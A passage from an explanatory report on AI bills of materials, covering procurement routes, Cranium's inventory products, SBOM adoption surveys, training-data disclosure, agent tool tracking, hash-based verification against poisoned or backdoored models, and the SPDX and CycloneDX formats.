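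The **demand-side** route could start sooner because it doesn't need an agreed format. A contract or regulation would require suppliers to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in their AI systems. Suppliers would have to use it to answer customers' questions, but wouldn't have to hand it over. If the Finance Q&A dataset turned out to be poisoned, the bank could ask every AI vendor whether its products were affected and expect a prompt answer. Friedman and Leiserson compare this to the payment card industry's security standard, which requires an inventory of software components without prescribing its exact form.

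This would give suppliers the incentive missing from Dambrot's argument, since the prospect of losing a government contract is a strong reason to comply. But customers would have to trust a supplier's word that its private inventory exists and is good enough. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this weakness and suggest that contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification would reduce the risk.

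They recommend pursuing both routes together. Talks about a standard may drag on if no customer is waiting for the result, while rushing to require AI-BOMs without a standard would leave vendors filling in a different form for every customer. The argument is persuasive, but they are asking the federal government to move toward a requirement only months after OMB moved away from one. They also want a neutral nonprofit to lead the process, and their own institute is a nonprofit that brings together government and industry.

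### How Cranium's products compare with the seven clusters

Cranium mostly describes the categories its AI-BOM and AI Card cover, while the G7 lists individual fields, so the comparison is rough. "Not specified" may mean only that Cranium's product descriptions omit a detail the software records.

| G7 cluster | What Cranium says its products cover |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Not specified |
| System level properties | Each system's owner and purpose; agents, their tools and the other agents they interact with |
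| Models | Models found in code |
| Dataset properties | Datasets found in code; for suppliers, what data their models were trained on |
| Infrastructure | Software libraries, other technologies and infrastructure |
| Security properties | Vulnerability report and compliance attestations in the AI Card |
| Key performance indicators | Not specified, though test attacks could supply security metrics |

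The components Cranium records overlap well with those in the G7 list. Cranium also records each system's owner, which the G7 list does not include as a separate element. Security teams need to know the owner when they have to get something fixed quickly.

The AI Card matches the G7's security properties less closely than it appears to. The G7's compliance element covers standards and certifications the producer has obtained, and certification usually involves an outside assessor, whereas suppliers make their own attestations in the AI Card.

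The dataset information on the G7's list is the hardest for a code scanner to collect. A scan of the bank's repositories could find the name of Past Chats and perhaps its location, and a program with access to the files could compute a hash. But the G7 also asks for the dataset's provenance and sensitivity. Unless the engineers recorded those in the repository, somebody at the bank has to fill them in by hand.

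## Doubts about AI bills of materials and the evidence on each

The strongest argument against AI-BOMs is that SBOMs have had limited success. Governments have promoted SBOMs since 2018, yet many companies don't produce them, and many of those that do hardly use them. An AI-BOM requires more information than an SBOM, about systems that change more often, from suppliers with more reason to keep it secret. People have to write part of it by hand, and usually no one checks their work. A company could therefore spend heavily on AI-BOMs and end up with tidy but outdated records that lead its managers to believe, wrongly, that its systems are secure.

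These doubts concern bills of materials in general. Moyle (2024) raises several of them in *Are AI BOMs the Future?*, an article for the professional association ISACA that doesn't mention Dambrot. Moyle is a security chief who has long argued for SBOMs. He thinks AI-BOMs are a sound idea but doubts whether companies will adopt them.

### Whether a list reduces risk

In Moyle's judgment, SBOMs probably play no part in a company's security program unless a regulator requires the company to create them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, later surveyed 334 organizations for *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026). The survey, conducted in late 2025, found that 78% had started adopting SBOMs, but 44% were still at the pilot or limited stage and only 9% had a mature, automated process.

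The survey mostly supports Moyle. More than 80% of the respondents were companies directly affected by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and 43% said the act had significantly accelerated their spending on SBOM tools. The survey provides little evidence about companies that face no such law. *SBOMs need proof, not just packaging* (Shaughnessy, 2026) reports a much lower number from a survey by DigiCert, which sells tools for signing SBOMs: only 11% of organizations were providing them. The two surveys measured different practices, since a company can make SBOMs for its own use without giving them to anyone.

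ENISA's figures are worse for SBOM use than for adoption. Two thirds of respondents reported a moderate or significant gap between generating SBOMs and using them, and 7% had closed it. When they bought off-the-shelf software, 78% rarely or never received an SBOM. Only 10% required SBOMs in their supplier contracts, which fits Friedman's complaint that suppliers provide no data because nobody asks for it.

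Supporters reply that a list is useful when someone discovers a serious flaw, as with Log4j. There is some evidence that SBOMs help find flaws. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) describes a study that ran vulnerability scanners on 1,151 SBOMs. More than 80% of the flaws it detected were of medium or high severity. But SecurityWeek reported in April 2026 that some skeptics see interpretation as the real problem. A scanner may return hundreds of matches, and someone still has to work out which ones an attacker could exploit.

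Evidence that SBOMs speed up repairs is harder to find. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) states that they do, but the study it cites, judging by that study's title, compares tools that generate SBOMs for Python programs.

The Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs much more common, but not necessarily more useful to customers. According to ENISA, manufacturers need to list only top-level dependencies, and must show the SBOM to authorities on request but don't have to publish it. Log4j was often several layers down, so an SBOM could comply with the act without listing it.

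A company could test the benefit of AI-BOMs with a drill. It would add a harmless, marked dataset to the training data of a few models, then ask two teams to find every affected product, giving only one team the AI-BOMs. If that team wasn't clearly faster or more accurate, the result would strongly support the skeptics.

### Closed models and undisclosed training data

Even a company that wants a complete AI-BOM may be unable to get one. IBM Research cites an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models account for about 96% of the revenue from running AI models for customers. The missing training data that Friedman and Leiserson expected will therefore affect many commercial products.

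The US Army's experience is also discouraging, because few buyers have more leverage over their suppliers. In 2023 a senior Army acquisition official said the Army was considering requiring AI-BOMs. By April 2024, Moyle reports, it had decided to ask contractors for a less detailed data sheet. He doesn't explain why, so it's unclear whether secrecy was the obstacle.

The best counterexample is IBM, which released information about its Granite 4.0 models and their datasets in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Rakesh Jain, the chief architect of the data platform behind Granite, explained that every developer writes its model cards differently, so a program can't use them without custom code. With the JSON files, IBM can generate model cards automatically and customers can check a model against their own policies. IBM calls this a first step toward a full AI-BOM, and Jain says most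 of the remaining information already exists.

This shows that a developer of large language models can disclose such information if it wants to, but not that others will. Granite already held first place in Stanford's index of model transparency, while many other companies had become less transparent in the latest rankings. Nagle also doubts that standardized disclosures alone would make customers switch, because users pay more for closed models even though they don't know what is in them.

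The problem extends beyond closed models. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free tool to generate AI-BOMs for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every AI-BOM had the basic fields that identify a model, but only 39% named a dataset and 73% gave a license. Only 211 had a description with real content.

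These scores depend on the tool as well as on what developers disclosed. Two fields, for autonomy and for compliance with standards, were empty in every AI-BOM, so the tool may not have been able to find that information even where a developer had published it. The scores also count a field as complete whether or not its contents are true. Still, most of these models had no named dataset, even though their developers had chosen to share the models publicly.

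The skeptics are largely right about training data, although a closed model's name and version are still enough to find the products that use it. The gap in training data information will close only if developers of the leading closed models start filling in the dataset fields, perhaps confidentially for large customers.

### Retraining and agents

An AI-BOM describes a system at one moment, so a bank that retrains its fraud model every week would need 52 a year for that model alone.

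Retraining is the more manageable problem because developers can generate a new AI-BOM each time they retrain a model. In ENISA's survey, 74% of respondents had at least partly automated SBOM generation for each release. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that does something similar for AI by copying structured information from the software developers use to manage training and using a language model to write the rest. In preliminary tests on eight projects, the tool was highly accurate on the structured fields but did worse on the written descriptions.

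The customer may still have an outdated SBOM. SecurityWeek points out that suppliers aren't universally required to send a new one when the software changes, and a customer who doesn't ask may never learn of the change.

Agents are harder to inventory because they choose tools while they run. *AgentFlow* (2026) compares two existing inventory tools and finds that neither records which agent can use which tool. Without that link, a security team can't trace a compromised tool to the agents that rely on it. The AgentFlow software recovers these links by analyzing the program's code, and also shows which models, prompts and other agents each agent connects to. But code analysis can't capture what an agent does when it runs.

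Other researchers therefore want to update the record from live systems. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) proposes three software agents for this, including one to watch for components a program loads as it runs. The group behind the SPDX format is also preparing fields for agents' identities and capabilities.

A company could instead enforce its AI-BOM. SBOM.EXE uses a Java program's bill of materials as a list of permitted code and stops the program if it tries to load anything else. Applied to agents, this approach would let them call only the tools in their AI-BOM. The list of tools would stay accurate, but the agents would lose the freedom to pick up new tools, which is part of their appeal. Companies that don't want that restriction could measure the problem by checking a month of logs and counting the tools their agents used that weren't in the AI-BOM.

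### Who checks the record

Zhang and colleagues found almost no consistent process for managing bills of materials and no authority that certifies them. A buyer has to rely on a few partial checks.

| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code scan | The code refers to the listed models, datasets and libraries | Anything the code doesn't mention, such as a supplier's training data |
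| Supplier attestation | The supplier has formally vouched for a statement | Whether the statement is true |
| Hash | The file is the same one that the record describes | Whether the file is safe |
| Signed hash | The holder of a particular digital key vouched for that file | Whether the signer was honest and well informed |

A hash is the firmest evidence of the four, but it shows only whether a buyer's model file is the one the AI-BOM describes. If the file's hash matches the one in the AI-BOM, it is that file, because with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. Zhang and colleagues warn that some bills of materials still use outdated functions without this protection.

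An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash beside it. A digital signature makes this much harder, because the attacker would need the supplier's private key to sign the new hash. According to Shaughnessy, only 17% of organizations that provide SBOMs always sign them.

Even a signed hash doesn't show what the file does. If a publisher adds a backdoor before calculating the hash, the hash will still match. Moyle cites the security company JFrog, which found models on Hugging Face with backdoors that gave attackers control of the user's computer.

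Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, propose a chain of signed hashes that runs from the datasets and training code to the finished weights. They present it as a way to detect data poisoning, but it can catch only tampering that happens after signing. They acknowledge that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean "secure", since the scheme assumes that the dataset providers and signers are trustworthy. They also leave for future work a way to withdraw a dataset's signature after someone discovers it was poisoned.

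Hashes also can't prove that a model came from a particular dataset. A supplier could train on one dataset, list a cleaner one and give correct hashes for both the clean dataset and the model. Lorenc (2026) makes the same complaint about ordinary software in *Why SBOMs aren't a silver bullet*, writing that an SBOM describes what ends up in the software, "not how it got there". Some researchers try to solve this problem by creating the evidence during training. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, which produces a signed AI-BOM as the model trains, and Laminator, which uses secure hardware to certify a model's properties.

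Rebuilding a system from its record is a more demanding check, because the rebuild will go wrong if the record omits something important. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) tried this in trusted research environments, which are secure systems for analyzing sensitive data such as health records. They added fields to CycloneDX for a model's hash, the source of its training data, its running conditions and a hash of its results. Automated programs inspected the software before each job, tracked what it loaded, looked up known vulnerabilities and linked the results to the AI-BOM.

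They then used the AI-BOMs to rebuild the software in four environments and reported that the copies matched the originals with 98.7% fidelity. In a separate audit, three of four sites produced exact copies. Across 17 workflows, 96.2% of the vulnerability matches were correct, and the system found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities it should have found. Analysts' average time per check fell from 110 minutes to 41.

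These are good results for the software part of an AI-BOM. But Radanliev and colleagues describe their tests as controlled and "replay-based", so the tests don't show how well the system would work with a careless or dishonest supplier. The vulnerabilities were flaws in software components, and none of the tests involved a poisoned dataset. The team also set out to compare its method with manual records and an ordinary SBOM, but doesn't report how many components each approach captured.

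An independent auditor could learn more by preparing several systems with known contents, putting some false entries in their AI-BOMs and counting how many each method catches. This test would also show how much a CodeSensor scan adds to what the supplier reports.

### Which standard to use

A buyer with 50 suppliers needs their AI-BOMs in a format its software can read and compare. Most will probably use SPDX or CycloneDX. The Linux Foundation introduced SPDX in 2010 to track open-source licenses, and OWASP, a software security nonprofit, later created CycloneDX with more emphasis on vulnerabilities. CycloneDX added support for AI models in June 2023, and SPDX followed in April 2024. Among ENISA's respondents, 44% used CycloneDX for their SBOMs, 29% used SPDX, and the rest used a proprietary format or no standard one.

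The two formats can describe the same component differently, which makes it harder to search across suppliers. Converters can help, but they can't fix disagreements about what belongs on the list. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) question whether people agree even on which components an SBOM should include. Zhang and colleagues describe a study that ran four SBOM generators on 7,876 open-source projects and found many inconsistencies between the results.

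Rajbahadur and colleagues give the most detailed account of how one of these standards came to cover AI. A working group formed in 2021 and held 82 meetings with 92 participants by May 2024. It considered 103 fields and kept 36 by its own count, although its totals of 20 for AI models and 18 for datasets add up to 38. Only 11 are required. Early drafts tried to capture everything, and practitioners objected that their companies didn't keep such detailed information. A comprehensive AI-BOM for a self-driving car could take up several gigabytes.

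In the first of four tests of the extension, the team compared its fields with existing rules. The fields could hold 13 of the 14 kinds of information needed to register a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, all except who took part in testing. They also covered everything the medical device rules required, but partly because much of that information could go into free-text boxes, which are hard for a program to check.

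The team then considered the six uses identified by the community group that worked through CISA. These were regulatory compliance, responding to vulnerabilities and incidents, legal and intellectual property checks, supplier risk, the risks of open-source models, and keeping track of models over their lifetimes. The team drew 46 requirements from eight studies of such uses and found a place for each one. Members of the CISA group and the SPDX group broadly approved, but said a line-by-line review would take more time.

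The team interviewed ten practitioners from outside the working group about what they would want in an AI-BOM, without showing them the proposed fields. The extension covered all their suggestions except configuration and deployment details, which the group had postponed to a later version.

In the industrial case study, conducted at a large multinational software company between June and September 2024, staff found that an AI-BOM could supply every item on the company's internal ethics and legal checklists and 60% of the fields in its model cards. When they tried to automatically collect information about other companies' models, they could fill only 40% of the AI-BOM's fields.

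That 40% is the most informative result because it shows how much of the form a company could fill in automatically for a model it didn't make. The other tests mainly show that SPDX has a place to put the information, which is necessary but not very surprising, since its designers had studied model cards and similar documents. The people who built the extension also did much of the testing.

Some academic schemes compete with the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. TAIBOM uses its own data model because, according to Safronov and colleagues, those formats don't link datasets and weights through signed hashes. Rajbahadur and colleagues object that TAIBOM is incompatible with existing tools. This is a serious objection because a company that already uses SBOM software won't want a second system just for AI. Other researchers avoid this problem by building on SPDX, as in AIGen, or on CycloneDX,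 as Radanliev and colleagues do. Signed hashes could probably be added to the existing formats too. The choice between SPDX and CycloneDX would matter little if records could be converted from one to the other and back without losing a field.
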